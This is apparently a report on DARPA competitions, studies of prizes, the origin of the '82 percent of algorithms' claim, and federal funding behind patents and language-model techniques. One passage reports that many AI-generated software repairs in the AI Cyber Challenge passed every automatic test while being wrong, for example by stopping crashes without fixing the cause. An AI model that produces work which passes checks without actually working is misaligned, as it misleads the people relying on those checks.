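DARPA's longest experiment with competition was in machine translation and speech recognition, and it offered no large cash prizes. In the 1960s, American experts had dismissed much of the research in these areas as unscientific, and funding shrank. When DARPA returned to the field in the 1980s, its programme managers wanted results they could defend, so they had research groups work on the same data and submit their output to the national standards agency, now called NIST. The agency scored the output against answers the groups had not seen.

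In *50 Years of Data Science*, Donoho (2017) calls this arrangement the "common task framework". It has a public dataset, competitors and a neutral referee. The Accelerator's challenges use the same basic design.

For speech recognition, NIST used the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If someone says ten words, and a speech recognition system gets one wrong and adds another, its error rate is 20 percent. Because the measure stayed the same, DARPA could see whether the research it funded was making progress. When systems became good at a task, the organisers introduced a harder one, moving from sentences about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, to newspaper articles read aloud and then to ordinary telephone conversations.

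Companies took part alongside universities. One company, Dragon Systems, released a popular program for continuous dictation in 1997. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of about 5.9 percent on telephone conversations from a 2000 NIST test, about the same as that of professional transcribers. The tests remained useful to companies long after the original DARPA projects ended.

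NIST also runs the Text Retrieval Conference, which began in 1992 with DARPA support and tests methods of searching large collections of documents. A 2010 study that NIST commissioned from RTI International estimated that each dollar spent on the conference brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. The estimate relies heavily on researchers' own views of what the shared data and tests had saved them, and people who chose to take part probably valued the data and tests more than others would.

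Unlike a one-off contest, the evaluations let a team with a promising method keep working on it until the next test, because DARPA was already paying many of the groups.

### What studies of prizes find

Success stories cannot show how much prizes achieve, because organisers tend to offer prizes in fields that are already attracting interest, where inventions might have increased anyway. Teams also choose whether to enter, so the best teams in a contest might have done good work without it. Economists have looked for settings that reduce these problems.

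Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied a century of contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held from 1839. The prizes attracted many more entrants and were associated with better patents in the same fields. The link with patent quality was especially clear in the years when the society rotated the types of machine eligible for prizes on a fixed schedule, which prevented it from favouring whichever technology was fashionable that year. Medals had more effect than money, probably because they helped to sell machines.

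*Prizes, Publicity and Patents* (Moser and Nicholas, 2013) examines prizes for work that inventors had already done. It compares technologies that won prizes at London's Great Exhibition of 1851 with others shown there that did not. American patents in the winning technologies rose by about 40 percent relative to the others, and Moser and Nicholas attribute much of the effect to publicity. They checked whether patenting in the winning fields was already rising faster and tried to account for the quality of the exhibits, although judges may have noticed promise that the data does not capture.

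A larger contest is not always better. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 programming contests on TopCoder. The site divided competitors into rooms of different sizes, so the researchers could compare groups that people had not chosen for themselves. Competitors made less effort on average when they had more rivals. But on problems where nobody knew which approach would work, a larger group was more likely to produce an exceptional solution.

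A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. If ten entrants each have a 2 percent chance of a breakthrough, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 percent. If fifty enter and the added rivalry halves each one's chance to 1 percent, the overall chance still rises to about 40 percent.

This supports using open contests for problems where the best approach is unclear, as it was for desert driving in 2004. Open contests can also reach people whom contracts do not. The White House science office (OSTP, 2014) reports that most participants in a DARPA radio contest had never worked with the Department of Defense. A few well-funded teams may be better for routine improvements to a known method.

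None of these studies follows an invention into military service. Patents measure invention, and a patented machine may never find a buyer.

### What separates contests that led to use

Four conditions recur in these histories: a realistic test, open results, money to continue and a buyer who wants the product.

| Competition | Test | Shared openly | Money afterwards | Likely buyer | Use so far |
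|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle races, civilian side | Full-length drives | Teams' technical papers | Google and other investors | Taxi passengers | Driverless taxis from 2020 |
| Vehicle races, military side | The same | The same | Separate research programmes | An Army programme, cancelled in 2009 | Trials, and a first production contract in 2026 |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Real programs with planted flaws | Complete systems | $1.4 million for work on real software | Developers and large software companies | Repairs within months |
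| xView damage assessment | Images of past disasters | Data and code | Further government-backed development | Disaster agencies | Search teams in Turkey, 2023 |
| Speech evaluations | Recordings, increasingly natural | Data and published methods | Years of DARPA contracts | Dictation and telephone companies | Products in the 1990s |

The civilian and military sides of the vehicle races make the most useful comparison because they shared the same contest, vehicles and published papers. The civilian side had an investor willing to wait, while the military side lost its intended buyer. This suggests that money and demand after a contest matter at least as much as its design. The comparison is imperfect because driving off-road under fire is a different technical problem from driving in Phoenix.

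A realistic test is not enough to get a technology deployed either. In DARPA's Robotics Challenge, which ended in 2015, robots had to open a door, turn a valve and climb stairs in a mock disaster zone. The winner took almost 45 minutes to complete eight tasks. The test showed how far the technology was from rescue work, but no emergency service was ready to pay for the remaining years of engineering.

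The Accelerator's contests have open data and, in several cases, open code, but apart from magnetic navigation, their organisers' accounts mention no buyer or budget for the next stage. By contrast, the Defense Innovation Unit's prize for driverless vehicles on bases offers successful companies a route to purchases from the start. The table cannot prove that any one condition is necessary, because it covers so few cases, most of them chosen because they are well known.

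### Do contests reward narrow gains?

Critics object that competitors improve whatever the score measures, which may not be what users need. For example, Netflix paid $1 million in 2009 to the winners of the Netflix Prize, a private contest, for a 10 percent improvement in predicting how customers would rate films. Netflix had adopted two methods from an earlier stage of the contest, but it never used the complete winning system because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

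The AI Cyber Challenge shows that a score can overstate how well an AI program repairs software. Zhang and colleagues had two basic AI programs attempt repairs on the competition's planted flaws and checked the results by hand. Between 38 and 46 percent of the repairs that passed every automatic test were wrong. Some stopped a program from crashing without fixing the cause, and others changed what the program did. Several finalists' systems made such mistakes less often, but the mistakes were still common.

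Supporters of contests can reply that narrow scores still identify better methods. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for the most famous image-recognition contest. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the published scores had overstated the models' accuracy. Yet the models that had done best on the old test generally did best on the new one, so years of competition on the same images had produced real progress.

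This reply answers only part of the objection. It shows that contests can rank methods on similar data, but a buyer also wants to know whether the best method is good enough for the job. Performance can drop considerably on harder data, as in the satellite contest, where the score fell from 0.95 to 0.81.

Organisers can reduce the problem by changing the test. DARPA moved its speech evaluations to harder recordings. Its vehicle races scored whole vehicles on an unfamiliar route, so a team gained little from perfecting one component. Human judgement also helps. Zhang and colleagues spent about two person-weeks checking the AI programs' repairs, a small cost compared with $29 million in prizes.

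## Did 82 percent of algorithms come from federally funded work?

Nobody has shown that 82 percent of algorithms came from federally funded work. The figure comes from a 2020 MIT study of where the inventors of important algorithms worked. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as putting a list in order. The researchers found that 82 percent of the algorithms they studied came from universities and other public or nonprofit institutions, but they did not know who had paid for the work. Other people added the words "federally funded" when they repeated the result.

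The third claim in the 2022 argument is therefore partly a guess. There is decent evidence that public and nonprofit institutions produced most of the algorithms in computer science textbooks. The share of them that the US government paid for is unknown, but 82 percent is almost certainly too high.

### Tracing the figure back

Gadepally and colleagues quote the 82 percent figure from the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. They attribute it to "some measures", but it comes from a single study.

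An almost identical sentence appears in chapter 11 of the commission's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021). In that chapter, the commission credits "a recent study" and adds that private companies produced the other 18 percent. Its footnote cites page 4 of *Building the algorithm commons*, by Thompson, Ge and Sherry (2020). Neil Thompson, who led the research, works at MIT's computer science laboratory and its business school.

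The sentence appears in the draft as part of a warning that a few large companies were coming to dominate AI. The commission argued that companies answer to shareholders and will not make uncertain bets on fundamental research. It said that machine learning had seemed to have no commercial promise twenty years earlier, and that federal money had kept it going. It then gave the 82 percent figure as further support.

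The commission had better evidence for that point in the preceding footnote, which lists funders of particular AI research. For example, the National Science Foundation supported Andrew Barto's work on reinforcement learning during the 1990s, when interest in AI was low. A few successes cannot establish an overall percentage, but these examples do identify who funded the research.

The warning about large companies stayed in the final report, and Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research* quotes it from page 186.

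### How the researchers counted

*Study: computing is made in America*, an article from Thompson's laboratory, MIT CSAIL, describes the method. The team went through more than 1,000 research papers and about 50 textbooks, looking for algorithms that solved a problem for the first time or improved on the best existing method. They listed about 300, then kept the 180 for which they could find information about the authors and their institutions.

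The algorithms belong to 128 "families", each a set of different ways to solve the same problem. One family sorts lists. Another solves the travelling-salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. *How quickly do algorithms improve*, an MIT News article on related work by the same group, describes the families as those that textbooks single out as most important.

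The study was mainly about geography. Researchers at American institutions made 64 percent of the improvements, and 40 percent of those came from people born in other countries. North America and Europe have 15 percent of the world's population but produced more than three-quarters of the algorithms. According to The Next Web's *The US increasingly has immigrants to thank for its algorithmic dominance* (2020), an extra $10,000 of income per person was associated with a bigger increase in contributions than an extra 100 million people.

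The split between types of institution was a separate result. If each of the 180 algorithms counts equally, about 148 came from universities and other public or nonprofit bodies, and about 32 from companies. Among universities, Stanford, MIT, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Illinois contributed the most.

The team had to leave out roughly 120 algorithms whose origins it could not trace, and these could change the result. The nonprofit and public share of the full list would be 49 percent if companies had produced all of them and 89 percent if companies had produced none. Neither extreme is likely, but an even split would still lower the share to 69 percent. It is safest to apply the 82 percent figure only to the algorithms the team could trace.

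Thompson's research group also gives companies more credit than the commission does in its sentence. In a short summary on its website, the group writes that "universities and large private labs (e.g. IBM)" played the biggest role.

### How the wording changed

The confusion began with the MIT laboratory's article, which presents the 82 percent as a finding that "highlighted the importance of federal funding for university research", although the number is about institutions rather than funding. The Next Web repeated the link to federal funding in November 2020. Two months later, the commission's draft described the institutions as federally funded.

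A later version of the claim covers only AI. *U.S. AI Policy Report Card* (Omaar, 2022), a report from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, states that only 18 percent of "AI algorithms in use today" came from the private sector and the rest from federally funded institutions.

| Where the figure appears | Which algorithms | Where 82 percent of them came from |
|---|---|---|
| MIT CSAIL, 2020 | "Influential" algorithms | Nonprofits and public institutions such as universities |
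| The commission's draft, January 2021 | Algorithms "in use today" | Federally funded nonprofits and universities |
| Gadepally and colleagues, 2022 | Algorithms "in use today" | Federally funded nonprofits and universities |
| Omaar, July 2022 | "AI algorithms in use today" | Federally funded institutions |

Omaar's version is the furthest from the research. MIT's examples, sorting and route-finding, are general computing tools. AI programs use many such tools, but so does almost all other software, so a count of them is weak evidence of who invented the methods particular to AI.

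Omaar also cites the number as evidence that companies confine their AI research to commercially relevant fields, but even the original finding could not show this. Companies could have produced 18 percent of the algorithms in every field, or all of them in a few fields and none elsewhere. Distinguishing these cases would require comparing the subjects that companies and universities worked on.

On a more charitable reading, the commission's phrase "federally funded university" could mean any university that receives some federal money, as every major American research university does. The sentence is then close to correct for the American institutions in the study. But read that way, it is not evidence that federal money produced any particular algorithm, and the commission was using it to argue for more federal money.

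### Who employs researchers and who pays them

In March 2021, the month the commission published its final report, an interviewer asked Thompson who funds the algorithms that public institutions develop. He replied that his team was looking into it, "but we don't yet know the answer" (Stack Overflow, *Forget Moore's Law. Algorithms drive technology forward*, 2021).

Thompson expected the funding sources to be mixed. Many algorithms come from mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, whose university salaries also cover time for research. Other researchers would have had grants from bodies such as the National Science Foundation.

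Universities pay salaries from many sources, including tuition, donations and state funding. Of the five leading universities in the study, Berkeley and Illinois are state universities, while Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon are private. A theorist at any of them might have found a better sorting method without a federal grant.

The study itself illustrates the difference between federal funding for a university and federal funding for a particular project. It came from MIT, which receives a great deal of federal money, but the article from Thompson's laboratory names the Tides Foundation, a private charity, as a supporter of the project. Under the commission's wording, the study would still be work from a federally funded university.

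Some famous algorithms show the same problem, whether or not they were among the 180. The simplex method finds the best way to divide limited resources among competing uses. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route through a network. The fast Fourier transform quickly splits a signal into its component frequencies.

| Algorithm | Where the inventors worked | Who paid | Type of institution | US federal money? |
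|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex method (Dantzig, 1947) | US Air Force | US government | Public | Yes |
| Dijkstra's algorithm (1956) | Mathematical Centre, Amsterdam | Mainly the Dutch state | Public or nonprofit | No |
| Fast Fourier transform (Cooley and Tukey, 1965) | IBM, Bell Labs and Princeton | The employers, with some US Army support | Mixed | Partly |

Counting by institution puts Dijkstra's algorithm in the same category as the simplex method, although only the simplex method received any American public funding. The fast Fourier transform is hard to classify because one of its inventors worked for IBM and the other for both a company and a university. They acknowledged Army sponsorship for the part of the research done at Princeton.

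### How large could the federal share be?

The study's two main percentages put some limits on the answer. American institutions produced 64 percent of the algorithms, and public and nonprofit institutions worldwide produced 82 percent. The share from American public and nonprofit institutions depends on where the companies were.

Suppose that every company in the study was American. Companies then account for 18 of the 64 American percentage points, which leaves 46 for American universities and other public or nonprofit bodies. If every company was foreign, all 64 points belong to those bodies. In general, the smallest possible overlap between two shares is their sum minus 100, and the largest is the smaller of the two:

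- smallest overlap: 64 + 82 − 100 = 46 percent
- largest overlap: 64 percent

| Share of all algorithms, % | If all the companies were American | If all the companies were foreign |
|---|---|---|
| American universities, nonprofits and public bodies | 46 | 64 |
| American companies | 18 | 0 |
| Foreign universities, nonprofits and public bodies | 36 | 18 |
| Foreign companies | 0 | 18 |

The true figure is probably near the bottom of this range, because two of the biggest corporate contributors, IBM and Bell Labs, are American. That would mean American public and nonprofit institutions produced about half of the algorithms.

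This calculation assumes that both percentages describe the same set of algorithms. The MIT article gives the 64 percent as a share of "improvements" and the 82 percent as a share of "influential algorithms", which may not be the same set. If the researchers calculated one share from a larger list than the other, the limits would change.

The range from 46 to 64 percent is based on where people worked, so it may not contain the federal share. The federal share would be lower if universities, states and charities paid for much of the American academic research, and higher if the government also paid for a lot of research in companies or abroad.

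Still, a federal share of 82 percent is very hard to reach, because American institutions of every kind produced only 64 percent of the algorithms. Even if the US government had funded all of those, including IBM's, it would also have had to fund half of the 36 percent invented abroad.

The commission's claim is slightly different because it leaves companies out. It would be true of the research itself only if the US government had paid for every algorithm that came from a public or nonprofit institution in any country. At least 18 percent of all the algorithms came from such institutions outside the United States.

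### Federal work that the count misses

Other mistakes make the government's role look smaller than it was. Stack Overflow and The Next Web list the RAND Corporation among the leading private contributors, alongside IBM and Bell Labs. But RAND is a nonprofit, and in its early decades the Air Force paid for most of its research. If Thompson's team put RAND with the companies, 82 percent is slightly too low even as the share from public and nonprofit institutions.

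The commission's footnotes include an example of federally funded work. Through RAND, the Air Force supported Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who in 1956 created the Logic Theorist, a program that proved mathematical theorems. The commission calls it the first successful AI program.

George Dantzig's career shows how a change of employer can affect the count. He moved from the Air Force to an advisory post in the Defense Department and then to RAND, according to *Who invented the great numerical algorithms*, a set of lecture slides by the mathematician Nick Trefethen. An algorithm he invented at the Pentagon would count as public, but one he invented a few years later at RAND might count as private, even though the Air Force was the main source of money in both places.

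Bell Labs also worked for the armed forces, for instance on the Army's Nike air defence missiles. But its parent, the telephone company AT&T, paid for much of its research, so the military work does not show that its algorithms were federally funded. Someone would have to look at the individual projects to find out which ones were.

Researchers in other countries can hold American grants too. The Air Force has long had an office in London that funds European scientists, and the Navy has a similar programme. An algorithm from a British university could therefore be federally funded, though it would count as foreign in the study.

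To illustrate how much these corrections could matter, suppose American companies accounted for 16 of the 18 percentage points that came from companies. American public and nonprofit institutions would then have produced 48 percent of all algorithms, and foreign ones 34 percent.

| Share of the work that the US government paid for | Moderate guess | Generous guess |
|---|---|---|
| At American public and nonprofit institutions | 70% | 90% |
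| At American companies | 25% | 50% |
| At foreign public and nonprofit institutions | 5% | 10% |
| Federal share of all algorithms | 39% | 55% |

Nobody knows the real percentages, but reaching 82 percent requires extreme assumptions. Even under the moderate guess, the US government would have paid for nearly two-fifths of the world's textbook algorithms, making it a remarkably important funder. A lower, more accurate number would still support the case for public research money.

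### Published algorithms and algorithms in use

The commission also changed which algorithms the figure describes. Thompson told Stack Overflow that the team found algorithms through textbooks and academic papers, so the data include only those that became public at some point. The commission's phrase "in use today" wrongly suggests that someone surveyed working software.

Companies often keep their best methods secret, while academics build their careers on publishing. Any list drawn from publications will therefore favour universities, even if companies invent just as much.

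The size of this bias is unknown. If companies had invented another 100 equally important algorithms and never disclosed them, the public and nonprofit share would fall from 82 to 53 percent. Thompson also said the team did not know how long companies such as IBM had kept their algorithms private before publishing. A company might have used a method for years before a textbook author could describe it.

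A list of published improvements also includes algorithms that hardly anyone uses any more. Suppose university researchers find four successive ways to solve a problem, each faster than the last, and a company then finds a fifth that replaces them all. Universities produced 80 percent of the improvements, but the only algorithm still in use came from the company. If companies had found the first four and a university the fifth, the count would give universities too little credit.

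Some algorithms also matter far more than others. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), a related study by Sherry and Thompson, found that around half of all algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved enormously. Counting every algorithm equally gives a minor refinement as much weight as an algorithm that made a whole field practical. The 82 percent figure could therefore understate or exaggerate the importance of universities, depending on whether they or companies produced most of the big improvements.

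The figure is also an average over about 70 years, which makes it a poor guide to who will invent the next important method. According to the summary from Thompson's group, the United States took the lead in algorithms after the Second World War, but its lead has faded in recent decades as first Europe and then Asia caught up. In AI, Brookings describes how companies have taken over much of the leading research from universities.

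### What the figure does support

The study reasonably supports the more modest claim that universities and other public or nonprofit institutions produced most of the published algorithms that textbook authors consider fundamental. The bias towards published work probably inflates the number, but universities would still have a majority unless companies kept a great many important algorithms secret.

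This fits Arrow's argument for public research funding, since a sorting method is useful to almost everyone who writes software. Thompson similarly says in the MIT article that it is "much more efficient for society" for one university researcher to find an algorithm and share it than for each company to invent it separately.

As a hypothetical example, if ten companies each spent $1 million finding the same method, society would pay $10 million for something a university could have found and published for $1 million. This argument does not depend on who paid for algorithms in the past, so it would be just as strong if the historical federal share were 30 percent.

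The figure gives much less support to public challenge problems, although Gadepally and colleagues say it "underscores the need" for them. Thompson expected university salaries and ordinary research grants to have paid for most academic algorithms, and neither requires a competition. If anything, the 82 percent suggests that universities did well under the usual funding arrangements.

Prothmann and colleagues cite more relevant precedents in their 2025 update: ImageNet and MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. Both sped up research through shared data and a common test.

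### How to measure the federal share

The easiest improvement would be to look up who funded each of the 180 algorithms. Many researchers name their sponsors in their papers, as Cooley and Tukey did. If an older paper does not name a sponsor, someone would have to search grant records and university archives. A small team could probably do most of this within a year.

The team would need a rule for research with several funders. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems* counts a system as a collaboration between industry and academia if at least 30 percent of the authors come from each. That dataset also sorts by employer, so it has the same limitation as the MIT study, but a similar threshold could work for funding. The simplest approach would be to publish two figures, one for algorithms that received any federal support and one for those that depended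 mainly on it.

Separating military from civilian agencies would also help. The Accelerator argues for Air Force-funded research, and a high federal share would be weak evidence for that argument if it came mostly from National Science Foundation grants.

Researchers would have to start from software instead of textbooks to say anything about algorithms "in use today". They could list the algorithms in widely used open-source programs, measure how often each one runs, and ask a sample of companies and military offices to do the same in confidence. A method that runs billions of times a day would then count for more than one that is only taught in courses.

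Many of these algorithms would have more than one origin. The National Academies' *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2012) traces CPLEX, a commercial program for planning problems such as airline schedules, to university research before 1985 and later work at start-ups and large companies, including IBM. A fair count would record both stages, because a university might have found the basic method while a company made it fast enough to sell.

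Even a perfect record of who paid for each algorithm would not show what would have happened without the money. More than one person can find the same algorithm, as Cooley and Tukey did when they rediscovered a method that the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out in 1805. If the government had not supported a project, a company or a foreign university might have made the same discovery a year later, or nobody might have made it for decades. To estimate the difference that federal funding made, researchers would need to compare fields where it rose or fell for reasons unrelated to how promising the fields were.

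## How much commercial technology, AI included, rests on federal research money?

Nobody has traced who paid for the algorithms behind the 82 percent figure, but researchers have traced the funding behind patents. *Government-funded research increasingly fuels innovation* (Fleming, Greene and colleagues, 2019) linked 28.2 percent of the US patents that American inventors received in 2017 to federally supported research.

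No comparable percentage exists for AI models, but the main ingredients of a language model can be traced one by one. US agencies paid for much of the oldest work, while the main advances since 2014 came largely from companies and a Canadian university.

### Patents that rely on federal research

Fleming and colleagues examined every US patent that went to American inventors from 1926 onwards. They counted a patent as relying on federal research if it met at least one of three conditions:

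- the government owns it
- it acknowledges government support, as the patent on Google's PageRank search method does
- it cites an earlier patent or scientific paper that acknowledges government support

By this measure, the share of patents that rely on federal research passed 10 percent in 1975 and 20 percent in 1997, according to ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank. It peaked at 30.0 percent in 2011 and levelled off. Companies account for most of the increase since the 1970s. Start-ups rely on federal research more than companies in general do. Between 1976 and 2016, 34.6 percent of patents from venture-backed firms cited it, compared with 21.7 percent of all corporate patents.

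The Department of Defense supported 6.2 percent of the 2017 patents, more than any other agency, followed by the health department with 5.4 percent and the National Science Foundation with 2.9 percent. Defence received 57 percent of the government's research and development money in 2016 but accounts for only about a fifth of the patents with a federal link. Much of that money pays for developing weapons, which leads to few civilian patents. The comparison is also rough because patents draw on research from many earlier years.

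#### Why a citation does not prove dependence

Applicants must tell the patent office about relevant earlier work, even if they learned nothing from it, and examiners add citations of their own. A Navy-funded paper therefore adds the same amount to a citation count whether the inventor took the central idea from it or a lawyer listed it among forty others.

A patent that cites more works is also more likely to cite a federally supported one by chance. Suppose 5 percent of the works a patent might cite had federal support. A patent that cites five works at random would have a 23 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a patent that cites ten would have a 40 percent chance. Fleming and colleagues tested for this effect and concluded that it does not explain the upward trend in the share of patents linked to federal research. The size of that share still depends on how much weight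 a single citation deserves.

Other errors make the federal share look too small. The count leaves out indirect links, such as a patent that cites a company paper that cites a federally funded one. It also leaves out what people learned as students on federal grants. And because it covers only patents, it is a poor guide to AI in particular, since AI companies protect much of their work through secrecy and copyright.

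Corporate patents that rely on federal research seem to matter more than other corporate patents. Those from 2010 received an average of 6.33 citations from other patents over the next five years, compared with 4.42 for the rest. The difference remained in comparisons of similar patents. Public research may have improved these inventions, but companies may also turn to it mainly for their most ambitious projects.

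Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say what would have happened without the federal money. Economists have tried to find out by studying what happens when public funding rises or falls.

### Does military research money replace companies' own?

Defence research could reduce private research by hiring engineers whom companies need. It could also increase private research, for instance by paying for a laboratory that a company then uses for civilian projects. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tried to measure which effect is larger.

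Governments may give money to industries that are already doing well, so a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers therefore calculated how much defence research money each industry would have received if its share of the national total had stayed fixed. Suppose aerospace normally gets 40 percent of a country's defence research money and textiles get 1 percent. If the total rises by $1 billion, the predicted increase is $400 million for aerospace and $10 million for textiles. Wars, elections and terrorist attacks drive most changes in the national total, so these predictions should have little to do with either industry's prospects. If aerospace companies then increase their own research more than textile companies do, the public money is a likely cause.

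The study applied this method to 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years. It also used records of French companies from 1980 to 2015, which show which firms received public money.

In the 2020 revision of a paper published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by about 5 percent. They estimate that $3.03 billion of defence research in American aerospace in 2002 led to an additional $1.95 billion of private research, or 64 cents per public dollar. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries.

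This is good evidence that military research does not simply replace private research, but weaker evidence that it is a good way to help the economy. US defence research spending rose by a third between 2001 and 2004, and Moretti and colleagues estimate that this added only 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. They also did not compare defence research with other public research.

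Some of the effect may come from the equipment orders that military build-ups bring, rather than from research grants, because companies may do more research in the hope of winning those orders. The estimate that American companies would spend $85 billion less on research without defence research funding should be treated with particular caution, because it applies results from ordinary budget changes to the loss of the entire budget.

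### Productivity gains from civilian and military research

In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, last revised December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens looked at the whole American economy over a longer period. Their main measure is total factor productivity, which rises when businesses produce more from the same labour and capital.

The researchers identified 257 large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies between 1947 and 2019. They read budget documents, presidential speeches, congressional reports and newspapers to find out why each happened. They set aside 46 changes that were responses to the state of the economy, such as extra health research money in the 2009 stimulus package. The other 211 had different causes, such as the space race or a new arms treaty. They then followed productivity for 15 years after these 211 changes.

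| | After an increase in non-defence research | After an increase in defence research |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity in the first years | No clear change | A temporary rise, from about year 2 to year 8 |
| Productivity after 15 years | About 0.2 percent higher | No lasting gain found |
| Where each extra dollar went, at the peak | Up to 32 cents to basic research and 20 cents to applied | Up to 66 cents to development |
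| Change in the stock of company-funded research, per extra federal dollar | Up by at most 20 cents | Up by 85 cents after about five years, later down by as much as 88 cents |

The productivity figures are for a 1 percent increase in the government's total stock of research. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that defence money leads companies to do more research at first, as do Moretti and colleagues. Moretti and colleagues relate private spending to government funding one year earlier, so their main estimate would not pick up a reversal a decade later.

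Fieldhouse and Mertens put the return on non-defence research at 140 to 210 percent. A simplified calculation shows where such a large number comes from. They estimate that increasing the stock of non-defence research by 1 percent raises business output by about 0.06 percent. That stock has averaged only 3.9 percent of GDP, so even a small effect on output is large compared with the cost:

0.06 / 0.039 ≈ 1.5

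An extra dollar of research stock adds about $1.50 to output each year. This figure excludes gains from the schools, universities and roads that state and local governments also built after the increases. By this estimate, non-defence government research accounts for at least a fifth of business productivity growth since the Second World War.

#### Why defence research might do less

One likely reason is that the military may classify its results, while a civilian agency usually wants others to use its own. Another is that defence money goes mainly to developing particular products, which are less useful to other people than basic knowledge. The benefits may also take longer than 15 years to appear. The estimates for defence are too imprecise to rule out a lasting gain.

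Some newer research is more favourable to defence. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens, Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025) found that increases in military spending raise output and productivity in the long run because more government money goes to research. Gazzani and colleagues (2025), by contrast, found substantial gains from inventions that the main civilian agencies supported.

Dyèvre (2024) used a different method, following individual companies and their patents, and also found that federally funded research makes companies more productive. In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Clancy regards this study and the one by Fieldhouse and Mertens as progress on a difficult problem, since careful studies of a single programme may not represent government research as a whole.

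None of these results applies directly to the AI research that the Air Force funds at MIT, because an average for all defence research mostly reflects weapons development. Open university research funded by the military probably spreads more like civilian research, but these studies do not estimate its effect separately.

### Where the parts of a language model came from

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it first to predict the next piece of text, then to give useful answers. The table traces seven ingredients of these models, based mostly on the original papers and what their authors say about funding.

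| Ingredient | Where the key work took place | Who paid | Type of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, from 1977 | University of Massachusetts | US Air Force, later the National Science Foundation | US federal |
| Backpropagation, 1985–86 | University of California, San Diego, and Carnegie Mellon | US Navy and the System Development Foundation | US federal and private charity |
| General computing on graphics chips, 2000s | Stanford, then Nvidia | Government grants, then Nvidia | US federal, then corporate |
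| ImageNet, a large labelled dataset, 2009 | Princeton | National Science Foundation and technology companies | Mixed |
| Attention, 2014 | University of Montreal | Mainly Canadian research agencies | Foreign public |
| The transformer, 2017 | Google | Google | Corporate |
| Training from human feedback, 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Private donors and Google's parent company | Private |

#### Backpropagation

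When a network makes a wrong prediction, backpropagation works backwards through its layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. The training program then adjusts every weight slightly:

change in weight = − step size × slope

The slope is how fast the error rises as the weight increases. If the slope is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1, the program lowers the weight by 0.02. Developers still train language models with refined versions of this rule.

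*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) acknowledges support from the Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation, a private charity. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a 1985 report by the same three researchers, shows that the Navy's money came from its research programme on personnel and training.

The Navy paid for important work on backpropagation, but the field would probably have had the procedure without the Navy's money. Rumelhart and colleagues note that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently discovered variants of it. Le Cun was working in France at the time.

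#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. Nobody has to give it the correct answers.

The Air Force began funding reinforcement learning research in 1977, according to Barto's *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The first project, at the University of Massachusetts, examined a theory by Harry Klopf, a scientist at an Air Force laboratory, that the brain tries to maximise something like pleasure instead of keeping itself in balance. The team had to deliver only annual reports and a final report. Barto and his student Richard Sutton rejected parts of Klopf's theory but kept the idea of learning from reward.

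Sutton's 1984 dissertation developed temporal difference learning, which improves a prediction by comparing it with a later one. A chess program, for example, can learn from a change in its estimated chance of winning without waiting for the game to end. *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems* (Anderson, 1986), by another student, combines reinforcement learning with backpropagation and lists three Air Force contracts. The National Science Foundation later funded the group.

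The case that public money made a difference is stronger for reinforcement learning than for backpropagation. Barto says that the idea was very unfashionable and that at times he could not get funding (Axios, *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners*, 2025). If even public agencies sometimes turned the work down, a company looking for a product would have been less likely to support it.

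Companies also contributed. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program at IBM that learned by playing against itself. By 1989 Sutton was working at GTE Laboratories, part of a telephone company, according to his address on a paper by Barto, Sutton and Watkins.

#### Graphics chips and labelled images

Manufacturers designed graphics chips to draw video games, which requires many small calculations at the same time. Neural networks require the same kind of calculation, but in the early 2000s programmers had to write their calculations as graphics operations to run them on these chips. Ian Buck and others at Stanford developed Brook, a programming language that removed much of this difficulty. Buck then joined the chip maker Nvidia, where he led work on CUDA, the software that most AI researchers came to use.

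Dally and Hanrahan, writing about graphics processing units (GPUs), say that government-funded academic research "directly led to the development of GPU computing". Both took part in the Stanford research and Dally is now Nvidia's chief scientist, so they know the history well but are not neutral. Gamers' purchases also paid for much of the chips' development.

ImageNet contributed only indirectly to language models, which learn mostly from unlabelled text. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two gaming chips. The result led companies to invest heavily in neural networks. The contest is probably the best example of a public challenge speeding up AI, but the result depended on a Canadian university and American consumer hardware as well as the dataset.

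#### The transformer and human feedback

The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models. Its central operation, attention, weights earlier words by their relevance to the one the network is processing. For example, attention can connect "it" with "trophy" in "The trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big."

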